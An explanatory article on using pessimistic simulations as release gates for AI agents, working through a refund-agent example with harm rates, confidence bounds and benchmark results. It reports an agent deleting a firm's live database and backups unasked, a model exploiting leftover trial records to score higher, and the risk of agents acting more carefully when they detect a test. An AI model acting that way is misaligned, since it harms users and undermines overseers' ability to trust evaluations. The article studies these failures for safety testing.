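# Pessimistic simulation as a deployment gate for autonomous AI agents

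## Simulation gates and the two ways they err

In pessimistic simulation, a developer tests an AI agent in a simulated version of its job before giving it access to real customers, files or bank accounts, and deliberately makes the conditions, the scoring or the pass mark harsher than the best estimate of live use. A representative simulation instead aims to match live conditions as closely as possible. Either kind of test can be used in a deployment gate, a rule fixed in advance that allows or blocks an agent's release based on the results. Other fields have older versions of this kind of testing. Traders test strategies on past market data before risking money on them, and robotics engineers test controllers in software before using them on a machine.

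### What an agent does, and why live tests are risky

*ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for AI agents, defines an autonomous AI agent as a system that is built around a large language model (LLM), keeps a persistent state between interactions, plans several steps towards a user's goal, calls external tools to carry out the plan, and can act without a person approving each step. LLMs are the text-generating programs behind chatbots, but an ordinary chatbot lacks the tools and the persistent state, so a bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it.

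Agents' tools make testing awkward. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly listed agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency. Action tools grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from download counts, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool, so the exact shares are uncertain, though the increase is hard to doubt.

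Some of these actions cannot be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, determined by what the tool does and how difficult a rollback would be in practice, regardless of who approved it. For example, a manager's prior approval doesn't make a payment to the wrong person any easier to recover.

Testing an agent on live systems exposes them to the mistakes the test is meant to find, and those mistakes can happen within seconds. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, based largely on the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, met a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting the company's live database and then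 the backups. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Rental businesses lost access to customer records and bookings, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Two days after the incident, Crane confirmed that the data had been recovered. PocketOS was not running a test, but a tester watching the screen would have had nine seconds to step in.

### The parts of a simulator

A simulator for an agent has four parts: simulated users, simulated tools, a task set and a grader.

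The simulated user is usually a second LLM playing the customer, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends for conversational agents. Zhou Yu, a computer scientist at Columbia University who founded the testing company Arklex, builds each simulated user from a profile, a goal and background information. In *From AI Agent Demo to Production*, Yu gives the example of a 20-year-old who has just bought a dress and wants to return it. The usual alternative is to ask colleagues to try the agent, but Yu complains that they only pretend to be customers and test the things that technical people think of.

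Simulated tools replace the order database, the payment system and anything else the agent can use. The simplest is a mock, which returns a made-up reply without doing anything. Ada's customer-service software uses live tools by default even in simulations, and the company tells customers in its documentation to mock every tool that creates, changes or cancels records. Without that step, a simulated conversation with a refund agent could trigger a real payment. A more elaborate approach is to have an LLM write the tools' replies. Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator* does this, and OpenAI did the same for coding agents in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), because real tool access would be "potentially dangerous".

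Each task in the task set has defined inputs and success criteria. An agent's behavior varies between runs, so developers run many trials. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. By the same arithmetic, an agent that makes a bad payment in 1 task out of 1,000 will get through 50 tasks without a mistake about 95% of the time. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks, which is sensible for a team that is still improving an early agent and can see large effects in small samples. But a set of that size is nearly useless for measuring a harm this rare, which takes thousands of tasks.

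The grader scores the result and may be ordinary code, another LLM or a person. Anthropic and Yu both insist that it should check the system's final state, because an agent can tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database holds no refund. Anthropic sketches a grader for a refund task that checks, among other things, that the agent verified the customer's identity, that it paid no more than $100, and that the system records the refund as processed. The commercial testing tool described in PolyAI's manual, *Simulation tests*, lets developers check both the agent's side of the conversation and whether it triggered the right operation with the right values.

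A grader like Anthropic's refund sketch mostly confirms that the agent pays when it should. Developers will find payments the agent should have refused only if some simulated customers have no right to a refund, and Anthropic advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. The choice of measure also matters. Yu's software reports scores for helpfulness, coherence, verbosity, relevance and faithfulness, and a developer can use a conversation score to pass or fail a build. An agent might do well on all five and still pay the wrong person once in every 200 conversations. A gate meant to prevent harm needs to measure the harm rate, which is the share of an agent's tasks that end in a specified harmful outcome.

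### The gate as a decision rule

The simplest gate releases an agent if its harm rate in the simulator, *s*, does not exceed the highest rate the developer will tolerate, *t*, and blocks it otherwise. The developer cares whether the harm rate in live use, *r*, stays within *t*, but nobody knows *r* at the time of the decision. The gate can therefore go wrong in two ways.

| | Live harm rate tolerable (*r* ≤ *t*) | Live harm rate too high (*r* > *t*) |
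|---|---|---|
| **Gate releases the agent** | Correct release | **False pass**: customers and the developer suffer more harm than the developer meant to accept |
| **Gate blocks the agent** | **False block**: everyone forgoes the use of an acceptable agent | Correct block |

Gates of this kind are in everyday commercial use. PolyAI, which sells voice and chat agents for customer service, describes a typical arrangement in documentation last modified in September 2026. An automated job, which can run without human involvement, tests the changed agent on a set of simulated conversations. The job publishes the change to live customers if the set passes and otherwise leaves the live agent as it was.

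OpenAI, a larger developer, put a gate much earlier in the process. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking alignment evaluations", which test whether the model keeps to what its developer and users intend. OpenAI introduced them before it let its own staff use the model widely as a coding agent. The card also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A gate has to determine whether a model's harm rate is below a tolerable level, and this comparison does not establish that for either model.

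Amazon Web Services (AWS) warns in *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* that thresholds that are too loose let false passes through, while thresholds that are too tight block legitimate changes. AWS recommends starting from the agent's current performance and tightening the threshold as the agent builds up a good record. This protects against a new version that is worse than the old one, but it doesn't help if the old one was already doing too much harm.

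Faulty tests can score an agent too low or too high, and Anthropic has examples of both from its own work. Its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found that the grader rejected answers such as 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after these faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive software framework. A gate based on the first score could have blocked a good agent. In some other internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records left over from earlier trials, and a gate based on those scores would have been more likely to pass an agent it should have blocked. These tests measured ability, with no money or data at stake, but a grader for harmful outcomes can err in the same ways.

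False passes get most of the attention because they lead to incidents and headlines. The harm from a false block depends on what happens without the agent. Suppose human clerks make 3 wrong payments per 1,000 refund requests and an agent would make 1. Blocking the agent then allows 2 wrong payments per 1,000 requests that releasing it would have prevented. A gate can avoid every false pass by blocking every agent, so a low false-pass rate alone does not make a gate good.

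### A refund agent that passes

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. The agent would read the customer's message, look up the order, apply the returns policy and, where the policy allows, send the money, which the shop cannot then recover. The harmful outcome is a wrong irreversible payment, meaning a refund to someone not entitled to it or for the wrong amount. The shop will tolerate a harm rate of at most 0.1%, or 1 wrong payment per 1,000 tasks. In 10,000 simulated tasks the agent makes 4 wrong payments, a rate of 0.04%, so taken at face value the simulation puts it well within the limit.

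Luck is a possible but weak explanation for the good result. If the agent's long-run harm rate in this simulator were exactly 0.1%, and the tasks were independent of one another, a run of 10,000 would produce 4 or fewer wrong payments only about 3% of the time. The shop could reduce that doubt by running more tasks, but this would only measure the agent's behavior in the simulator more precisely. If the simulated customers were unlike the shop's real customers, no number of runs would show how the agent would treat the real ones.

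The pass is meaningful only if the live harm rate is no more than two and a half times the simulated one. Fairly ordinary faults in the simulator can use up that margin, even though it sounds generous.

The agent's overall error rate depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose all 4 wrong payments came from one awkward kind of request, such as a customer claiming a refund on an order that someone else paid for, and that such requests made up 200 of the 10,000 simulated tasks. The agent then gets 2% of them wrong. If they make up 6% of live requests, rather than the 2% in the simulation, the same agent makes 12 wrong payments per 10,000 tasks, or 0.12%, which is over the limit.

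The grader must also be accurate. If it misses 60% of wrong payments, the 4 it recorded imply that 10 occurred, which puts the agent at the limit even if live conditions match the simulation. Smaller errors in the simulator and the grader multiply. If awkward requests are twice as common in live use as in the simulator, the rate rises to 0.08%. If the grader misses a third of wrong payments, it rises to 0.06%. Either error alone leaves the agent within the limit, but together they raise the rate to 0.12%.

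The simulated customers must also pressure and mislead the agent about as much as real ones do, and the simulated payment system must be slow or ambiguous about as often as the real one. The agent, too, must act in the test as it will in deployment. Anthropic asks that the agent under test function roughly like the one in production, and lists false confidence among the drawbacks of automated tests that do not match real usage.

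The sim-to-real gap is the difference between an agent's behaviour or results in a simulator and in live use. For harm rates it is *r* − *s*. In the shop's case, a live rate of 0.12% would mean a gap of 0.08 percentage points and a false pass. The gap can also be negative. If the developer filled the simulator with fraudsters and most real customers are honest, the live rate might be 0.01%, and the simulated result would overstate the danger. The shop cannot tell which case applies before release, because there is no live rate yet. It can begin to find out by giving the agent a small share of live requests, though it would bear the loss from any wrong payments the agent makes in the meantime.

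The shop could also build in a margin beforehand, either by lowering the pass mark to 0.02%, which this agent would fail, or by making the simulated customers more dishonest than it expects the real ones to be. If the live harm rate would be 0.12%, either change might prevent a false pass. If the live rate would be 0.03%, a block would deprive the shop of a useful agent. The question is whether developers who make their simulations or scoring deliberately pessimistic reach safer release decisions than those who aim for a representative simulation, and how many acceptable agents they turn away.

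## Four ways to make a simulated test pessimistic

A developer could make the refund shop's test pessimistic by lowering the pass mark or by simulating more dishonest customers, but these changes correct different errors. A developer can also take the worst result from several simulators, or allow for chance and known optimism in the measured harm rate. The table gives each method as a release rule, where *s* is the simulated harm rate and *t* is the highest tolerable rate.

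| Method | Release the agent only if | Error it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher scenarios | *s*(*D*′) ≤ *t*, where *D*′ is a harsher mix of tasks and conditions than the expected mix *D* | Unusual live conditions |
| Worst-case estimate | max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₘ) ≤ *t*, over *m* simulators that could each be right | An uncertain simulator |
| Confidence bound or haircut | *U* ≤ *t*, where *U* is an upper confidence bound on *s*; or *s* + *h* ≤ *t*, where *h* is a haircut | A small sample (bound) or a simulator known to be optimistic (haircut) |
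| Stricter pass mark | *s* ≤ *t*′, where *t*′ is lower than *t* | Mistakes that cost more than *t* allows for |

### Harsher scenarios

In a harsher simulation, more customers lie, lose their temper or leave out information than the developer expects in live use, and more tools fail. Suppose fraudsters target the shop for a few weeks, and claims on orders that someone else paid for rise from 2% to 7.5% of requests. The agent gets 2% of these claims wrong, so in 10,000 tasks with the harsher mix it makes 15 wrong payments, a rate of 0.15%, and the gate blocks it.

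The 0.15% forecast applies only to the bad weeks. The shop could also weight the same results back to the normal mix. Fifteen mistakes in 750 claims is 2%, so if such claims are 2% of live requests, the overall harm rate is again 0.04%. This technique is called importance sampling. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) describes it as a way to study failures too rare to turn up in ordinary runs. Adding extra hard cases therefore makes a test pessimistic only if the results stay unweighted.

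ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues released in 2023, was an early system for deliberately putting agents in difficult situations. GPT-4 simulates the tools, generating the replies that a bank, a smart lock or a medical records system would give. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), ToolEmu covers 311 tools and 144 test cases, and testing takes about 15 minutes, compared with 8 hours in real sandboxes.

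ToolEmu's adversarial emulator makes the test harsher by setting up situations in which the agent is more likely to go wrong. It builds each situation from a harmless user instruction with something important missing and a list of risky actions the agent might take (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025, *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*). Human reviewers agreed that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found were real-world risks. In a gate, the other 31.2% would make false blocks more likely.

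Bonagiri and colleagues ran 12 models against this emulator. When they told Claude Sonnet 4 to stop whenever it could not rule out harm, its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2 on a scale of 0 to 3, and it quit 72% of the tasks. Quitting that often may be sensible when every task contains a trap, but a gate that used only such tasks would not test whether the agent also quits ordinary ones.

Newer tests give developers more control over what goes wrong. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) has one of the simplest controls, which rejects tool calls at random with a probability of 0.1 or 0.3. That probability is a pessimism level, which measures how far the test has moved from the best estimate towards harm.

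Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built simulated customers who ask for unavailable services, digress, get angry or send half-finished messages. A tracker makes sure that they still give the agent everything it needs. On a set of airline and retail tasks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 45.5% of the time with cooperative customers, 45.1% with angry ones, 39.5% with ones who digressed, and 33.8% with ones who were angry and also digressed. A developer has to measure how much harder each behavior makes the test, because how unpleasant a customer seems is a poor guide.

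Another approach is to search for the most damaging conditions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, took types of user and tool error from real interaction logs, then tuned an error-generating LLM's instructions to lower a reference agent's score as much as possible. Every task had to remain solvable, so that a failure would be the agent's fault. They then froze the instructions and tested 24 models. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 61% with tool errors and to 72% with user errors. Qwen3-Max scored higher than GPT-5.2 without added errors (87%) but lower with tool errors (56%). A harsher test can therefore change which of two agents a developer prefers.

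### The worst of several plausible simulators

Sometimes the developer does not know which simulator is right even for normal conditions. *SimVerity* (2026) gives an example from SimuHome, a simulated smart home. Waiting three seconds before checking the lights raised one agent's success rate from 44% to 62%. A developer who is unsure how quickly real lights respond has no obvious reason to choose the higher rate.

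The refund shop might be unsure how hard real customers press a false claim. It could have three different LLMs play the customers in the same 10,000 tasks, and the agent might make 4, 7 and 12 wrong payments. The average error rate is just under 0.08%, which would pass, but the gate uses the worst-case estimate of 0.12% and blocks the agent.

Each simulator in the set has to be one that the developer thinks could be right, whereas a harsher scenario can go beyond what anyone expects. The developer has to be selective about which simulators to include, because adding one can make the worst result worse but never better. A developer who keeps adding simulators will eventually block every agent.

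An even stricter version takes the worst outcome for each task before averaging. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines the worst-case success score as (1/*N*) Σᵢ minₘ *s*ᵢ,ₘ, where *s*ᵢ,ₘ is the outcome of task *i* under condition *m* and *N* is the number of tasks. If the three simulated customers trick the refund agent on entirely different tasks, the shop would count 4 + 7 + 12 = 23 wrong payments, or 0.23%, nearly twice the highest rate in any one simulator. This forecast would be right only if every customer used whichever of the three approaches worked best on the agent.

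Khor and Weng replace the list of simulators with a continuous range. They start from *q*, the distribution of states a robot visits in the simulator, and look for the distribution *ρ* with the worst expected result, subject to *D*(*ρ*‖*q*) ≤ *k*. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To make the problem easy to solve, they replace this limit with a stricter one, Σ(*ρ*²/*q* − *ρ*) ≤ *k*.

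For the refund agent, a *k* of only 0.0016 allows the harm rate to triple, from 0.04% to 0.12%. A limit that looks tiny can be very pessimistic when harms are rare, so the developer should convert *k* into the harm rate it allows before adopting it.

### Confidence bounds and haircuts

With 4 wrong payments to go on, the shop's measured rate of 0.04% may be too low by luck. The standard remedy is an upper confidence bound, which Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, apply to simulated robots. For *x* harmful outcomes in *n* tasks, the bound is

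*U* = max{*q* : P(*X* ≤ *x*) ≥ *δ*},

where *X* is the number of harmful outcomes in *n* independent tasks with true harm rate *q*. In words, *U* is the highest harm rate at which a result this good would still occur with a probability of at least *δ*. Taking *δ* as 5% gives a one-sided 95% bound. For 4 in 10,000 it is about 0.092%, so the agent narrowly passes. A fifth wrong payment would have raised the bound to 0.105% and blocked it, as would asking for 99% confidence, which gives 0.116%.

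Vincent and colleagues prove that a gate of this kind accepts an unsafe system with probability at most *δ*. If *δ* is 5%, more than 5% of released agents could still be unsafe, because that share also depends on how many unsafe agents developers submit. The proof assumes that the simulator matches live conditions exactly.

The bound is most useful when the sample is small. An agent that makes no wrong payments in 50 tasks has a 95% upper bound of 5.8%, and it would need almost 3,000 tasks without a wrong payment to bring the bound below 0.1%. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes gates that return pass, fail or inconclusive. With 95% bounds in each direction, the refund agent would pass with up to 4 wrong payments in 10,000 tasks and fail with 16 or more. Between 5 and 15 would be inconclusive, and a pessimistic gate would block the agent until the shop had run more tasks.

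A haircut adjusts a simulated result for optimism that more runs would not remove. It is subtracted from a success score or added to a harm rate. Vincent and colleagues show how to combine a haircut with the confidence bound *U*. If the live failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most *α*, the developer adds *α* to *U*. They suggest estimating *α* from past experience or by comparing simulated and real runs. An *α* of 0.01 percentage points is enough to turn the refund agent's narrow pass into a block. Traders use a related correction, the deflated Sharpe ratio, when they have picked the best of many strategies.

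### Stricter pass marks and repeated success

A stricter pass mark makes the test more pessimistic without changing the simulator or the measurement. A mark of 0.02% would block the refund agent. Whether that is reasonable depends on the cost of a mistake. If the agent saves the shop 10 cents per request, the shop breaks even at a harm rate of 0.1% when a wrong payment costs $100, and at 0.02% when it costs $500.

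For a fixed number of tasks, a confidence bound works as a stricter pass mark. With 10,000 tasks, the 95% bound has the same effect as a pass mark of 0.04%. A larger sample raises the error rate the bound allows, because luck affects the result less. With 100,000 tasks, the bound would allow up to 83 wrong payments, or 0.083%, while the 0.02% pass mark would stay the same.

A pass mark that sounds high may not be pessimistic. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation gate that approves agents with a pass rate of at least 95%, rejects those below 80% and sends the rest to a person. If every failed scenario were a wrong payment, an approved agent could make wrong payments in 5% of scenarios, which is 50 times the harm rate that the refund shop tolerates.

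Developers can also demand that an agent succeed every time it repeats a task. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced this score in *τ-bench*, a set of simulated airline and retail tasks in which an LLM plays the customer and a program compares the final database with the only correct outcome. Their score, pass^*k*, is the chance that all *k* independent trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

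C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The older pass@*k* is far more lenient, since it counts a task as solved if at least one of the *k* trials succeeds. That suits programming problems, where automatic checks can pick out the working answer. A customer who has received the wrong refund gets no such choice.

GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single trial, but its score for succeeding in all eight trials was below 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, that score would have been about 2%. So it must have solved some tasks almost every time and been unreliable on others.

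Small samples make the score erratic. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and so scores 2.2% at *k* = 8, which the paper presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time. With ten trials of one task, the estimate can only be 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so it is informative only when averaged over many tasks.

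The all-*k*-trials score measures consistency, so it is a poor substitute for the harm rate. Suppose two agents each fail in 20% of attempts. One always fails on the same fifth of the tasks and scores 80% at *k* = 8, while the other fails at random on every task and scores 17%. If the failures are wrong payments, both agents cost the shop the same. Repeating hard tasks still helps expose rare mistakes. If the shop ran each of its 200 awkward claims eight times, it would expect the agent to fail at least once on about 30 of them, compared with 4 if it ran each claim once.

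### What agent tests use in 2025 and 2026

The all-*k*-trials score is still in use. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released an expanded version, τ³-bench. Its banking tasks require an agent to find the right rules and tools in about 700 documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent solved 25.5% of these tasks on one trial, and that no agent solved more than 13.4% on all four trials.

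Many recent tests combine repetition with harsher scenarios. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) defines *R*(*k*, *ε*, *λ*) as the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* trials when the task's wording is disturbed to level *ε* and tools fail at level *λ*. Agents succeeded 96.9% of the time with undisturbed wording and 88.1% at *ε* = 0.2. The study used only 20 tasks, with two trials of each, but a developer could use the same notation to state exactly how harsh a gate is. *DuMateBench* (2026) combines missing information, unstable tools and noise in the same tasks, which come from real user sessions.

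In the broadest of these studies, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, reworded the instructions in five ways and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models handled the tool failures well, but rewording caused more trouble. In the customer-service tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

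Rabanser and colleagues define robustness as the success rate under disturbance divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that solves 30% of tasks with or without faults scores 1, so the score doesn't measure whether the agent is good enough to deploy. They keep safety violations out of their overall average because an average can hide a rare disaster, and they suggest minimum safety and consistency thresholds before an agent goes into production.

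Confidence bounds and worst-case estimates are less prominent in these agent tests, except in Bhardwaj's gates. A developer who copies a typical benchmark is therefore better protected against difficult users and broken tools than against errors caused by a small sample or a simulator that is wrong throughout.

### When the methods disagree

The refund agent passes under the 95% confidence bound and fails under the other three rules, but for other agents the bound can be the strictest rule. Suppose a second agent makes no wrong payments in 1,000 tasks, even with the harshest customers and in every simulator. It passes the other three rules, but fails under the confidence bound because its upper bound is 0.3%, above the 0.02% pass mark.

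The bound corrects only for chance, so it produces a false pass if the simulated customers were too honest and the refund agent's live harm rate is over the limit. The other three rules produce a false block if the live rate is within the limit.

When the shop combines several methods, their margins multiply, and the result may be far above any harm rate it thinks likely, even though each step is easy to defend. If the shop takes the worst of the three simulators and then puts a 95% upper bound on that simulator's 12 wrong payments, it gets 0.19%, almost five times the rate it first measured.

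### Red-teaming, stress testing and domain randomisation

Red-teamers search for any way to make an agent fail, and may try hundreds of attacks to find one. This produces a list of weaknesses but no harm rate, since the testers chose the attacks because they worked. A gate that blocked every agent with a known weakness would depend heavily on the testers' skill and patience. Wang and colleagues begin with a similar search, but then fix the conditions and measure how often each agent fails under them, which gives a rate that a gate can use.

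In a stress test, a developer looks for the point at which a system breaks, for example by raising the share of failing tools from 5% to 10% to 30% and noting where the agent's results become unacceptable. Gupta calls the corresponding point on the *R*(*k*, *ε*, *λ*) surface the critical threshold. For a pessimistic gate, the developer instead chooses one level of difficulty before the test and releases or blocks the agent based on its result at that level.

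In domain randomisation, engineers vary the simulator's physics, shapes and visual details during training so that the robot does not rely on one version of the world. This changes the robot's behaviour, whereas a deployment gate only tests it. Engineers can still give the trained robot either a representative or a pessimistic test before release. If the test varies the same features over the same ranges as the training did, a pass is little evidence of how the robot will behave outside those ranges.

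## The argument that passing a harsher test shows an agent is safe

People who argue for pessimistic simulation usually reason that an agent that copes with worse conditions than it will meet should cope with the ones it does meet. By the same reasoning, an engineer who has parked 40 tonnes of lorries on a bridge can let 20 tonnes cross it. The full argument has six premises.

1. The developer knows which changes to a test make it harsher.
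2. An agent that is safe under harsher conditions is also safe under milder ones.
3. The simulated conditions include the causes of live failures.
4. The agent's good score does not come from picking the best of many candidates.
5. The agent behaves in the test as it does in live use.
6. Blocking an agent is the safer error.

The conclusion is that developers make safer release decisions by requiring agents to pass a harsher test than by relying on a representative simulation. Premises 1 to 5 support the claim that an agent that passes will be safe. The argument also needs premise 6, because a harsher test usually blocks more acceptable agents.

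Premise 3 is false if a live failure has a cause that appeared in no simulated run. Premise 4 is false if the chosen agent's advantage disappears when the developer tests it on new tasks. Premise 5 is false if the agent can tell that it is being tested and takes more care then than it does with real customers. Premise 6 is false if a blocked agent would have prevented more harm than it would have caused, for example by replacing clerks who make more wrong payments than it does.

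The analogy with the bridge depends on premises 1 and 2. They matter most when the developer makes the scenarios harsher. The argument needs neither premise when the developer only sets a stricter pass mark, because the agent is still measured under the expected conditions, and a harm rate below 0.02% is also below 0.1%.

### Knowing which conditions are harsher

Some conditions don't get steadily harsher in either direction, unlike the load on a bridge, where more weight is always harder. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) models a controller that must keep water tanks from running dry or overflowing. Raising the water level makes one failure less likely and the other more likely, so the safest level is somewhere in between. That level is almost never exactly halfway, because the tanks fill and drain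 at different rates and the sensors make mistakes. The amount of information a customer gives a refund agent may work similarly. The agent has to guess if it gets too little, and may miss the detail that should have stopped the payment if it gets too much.

Even when a condition seems to have an obvious harsh end, the results may not follow a clear pattern. In Shim and colleagues' simulations, angry customers barely lowered the agent's success rate. *ECom-Bench* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) varied anger together with patience and clarity. It tested GPT-4o on 20 customer-service tasks chosen because the customer's manner strongly affected them.

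| Customer | Success on one trial, calm / angry | Success on all three trials, calm / angry |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and clear | 58.3% / 55.0% | 30% / 30% |
| Impatient and clear | 48.1% / 46.6% | 20% / 25% |
| Patient and vague | 45.0% / 45.0% | 20% / 30% |
| Impatient and vague | 45.0% / 40.0% | 20% / 10% |

Anger never raised the single-trial success rate, but in two of the four rows the agent was more consistent with angry customers than with calm ones. With 20 tasks, each task is worth five percentage points, so these differences amount to one or two tasks and may be due to chance. The experiment also measured success, and an agent that fails to complete a refund has not necessarily paid the wrong person, so the results give a developer little reason to expect either more or fewer wrong payments with angrier customers.

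### From harsh conditions to mild ones

Premise 2 can be written as an inequality. As before, *D* is the expected mix of tasks and conditions, *D*′ is a harsher mix, and *s* is the agent's harm rate in the simulator. The premise is that, for every agent the gate may have to judge,

*s*(*D*) ≤ *s*(*D*′).

If an agent passes the harsher test, then *s*(*D*) ≤ *s*(*D*′) ≤ *t*, so it would also have passed the representative test. The gate would also work under a weaker premise, which allows an agent to do slightly more harm in mild conditions than in harsh ones, as long as the harm stays within *t* in both.

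Cleaveland and colleagues call an assumption of this kind "monotonic safety". Under this assumption, if an engineer ranks one state of a system as safer than another, the system must be at least as likely to avoid an accident when it starts from the safer state. They use the assumption to simplify models of automated braking. Where the model lets a car move to either of two states, they keep the one ranked as more dangerous and delete the other. They prove that the simplified model never overestimates the car's safety if the ranking is right.

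They also show how it can be wrong. In one example, a car travelling at 11 metres per second looks for an obstacle once a second and must see it at the first look to stop in time. Its chance of doing so is 35% from 13 metres and 30% from 14, so starting a metre further away makes a crash more likely. In another example, the car brakes hard only within 11 metres of the obstacle. One second after starting from 20 metres, a car travelling at 9 metres per second is close enough to brake hard, while a car travelling at 8 is still 12 metres away and brakes gently. If each look has a 50% chance of detecting the obstacle, the faster car stops in time in 50% of cases and the slower one in 34%.

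In the small models that Cleaveland and colleagues checked for such reversals, the assumption held in most states. The simplified models did not overstate safety in practice, even where the proof no longer applied. So premise 2 can be a good working assumption for a braking system, because engineers understand its physics and can look for exceptions in small models. The refund shop has no comparable model of its agent.

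Suppose the refund agent hands every hostile customer to a human clerk, who catches any fraud, and deals with polite customers itself. It pays 15% of polite fraudsters. The shop expects 100 fraudulent claims in 10,000 requests, 80 of them polite, so the agent would make 12 wrong payments, a rate of 0.12%. For the harsher test, the shop doubles the number of fraudsters to 200 and makes 180 of them hostile. That leaves 20 polite ones, and the agent pays 3 of them, a rate of 0.03%. The inequality now runs the wrong way:

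*s*(*D*) = 0.12% > *t* = 0.1% > *s*(*D*′) = 0.03%.

The agent passes the harsher test, although it would have failed the representative one. Being more pessimistic about the result would not have helped much. The agent would still have passed if the shop had halved the pass mark to 0.05%, or if it had kept the pass mark and used a 95% confidence bound, which raises the estimate only to 0.078%.

Someone who favours harsh tests could reply that the shop misjudged which condition was harsher, since this agent does more harm with polite fraudsters. That reply defends premise 2 but weakens premise 1. If "harsher" means "more likely to make this agent do harm", the inequality is true by definition, but the shop cannot know which condition is harsher until it has tested the agent in both. The order would be reversed for an agent that gives in to shouting, and might be reversed for the next version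 of the same agent. The developer fixes the gate in advance, often before the agents it will be used on exist.

The polite fraudster is an invented but plausible case. *AgentWorld* illustrates its testing software with another invented example, an agent that works for three of four simulated customers, including a confrontational one, but is too compliant with a customer who is polite and easily distracted. The paper also raises the more usual worry that polite customers may make a test too easy and hide real problems. Polite customers can reveal some mistakes and hide others, whether in the same agent or in different ones.

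There is better evidence that agents can do serious harm when nobody is hostile. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes small changes to ordinary computer tasks, runs an agent on them, and uses the outcome to refine the wording. The instructions had to stay realistic and harmless. In one task, a user wanted a remote-access account with limited privileges, and the agent switched on password logins for the whole machine, which made the machine easier to attack. The system drew harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku in up to 72.5% of its starting scenarios for operating-system tasks, and in 60.8% of those involving several applications.

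The system kept searching for wording that would cause trouble, so these percentages are not harm rates for ordinary use. Jones and colleagues also did not compare the same agents with and without an attacker, so they did not show that mild conditions are more dangerous. But the failures came from ambiguous requests, and a developer who replaces ordinary requests with attacks will have fewer chances to find such failures.

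### Robots that survive the harder test and fail the easier one

Robot engineers often start with the scenarios that look most dangerous, expecting to find failures sooner. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, proved that this has no advantage if the tester knows nothing about the robot. Their no-free-lunch theorem compares two testers who have the same scenarios available but try them in different orders. For any sequence *g* of *m* test results,

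Σ P(*g* | *f*, *m*, tester 1) = Σ P(*g* | *f*, *m*, tester 2),

where each sum runs over every possible system *f*. Averaged over all possible systems, both testers are equally likely to get any given sequence of results, so neither finds failures faster.

An example with two scenarios shows why. Suppose a robot can pass or fail a hard push and can pass or fail a gentle one. If all four combinations are equally likely, a tester has a 50% chance of finding a failure on the first run, whichever push comes first. Premise 2 rules out the robot that survives the hard push but falls at the gentle one. Of the three kinds left, two fail the hard push and only one fails the gentle push, so the hard push is the better first test, entirely because of premise 2.

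The theorem assumes that every possible system is equally likely, which is not true of real machines. Weng and colleagues concede that the condition fails for their own simulated car, which cannot accelerate at will or slide sideways and normally stays put once it has stopped. An AI agent's responses are also related to one another, so an agent that mishandles a claim on somebody else's order will probably mishandle similar claims. Adversarial testing can therefore still be useful, but the theorem implies that a developer's idea of "harsher" helps only to the extent that it reflects real knowledge of the system under test.

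The theorem also does not cover comparisons between testers who can do different things to the robot, such as pushing it with different forces or driving in front of it in different ways. Weng and colleagues give examples of such cases in which a robot that is safe under the more aggressive test is unsafe under the milder one.

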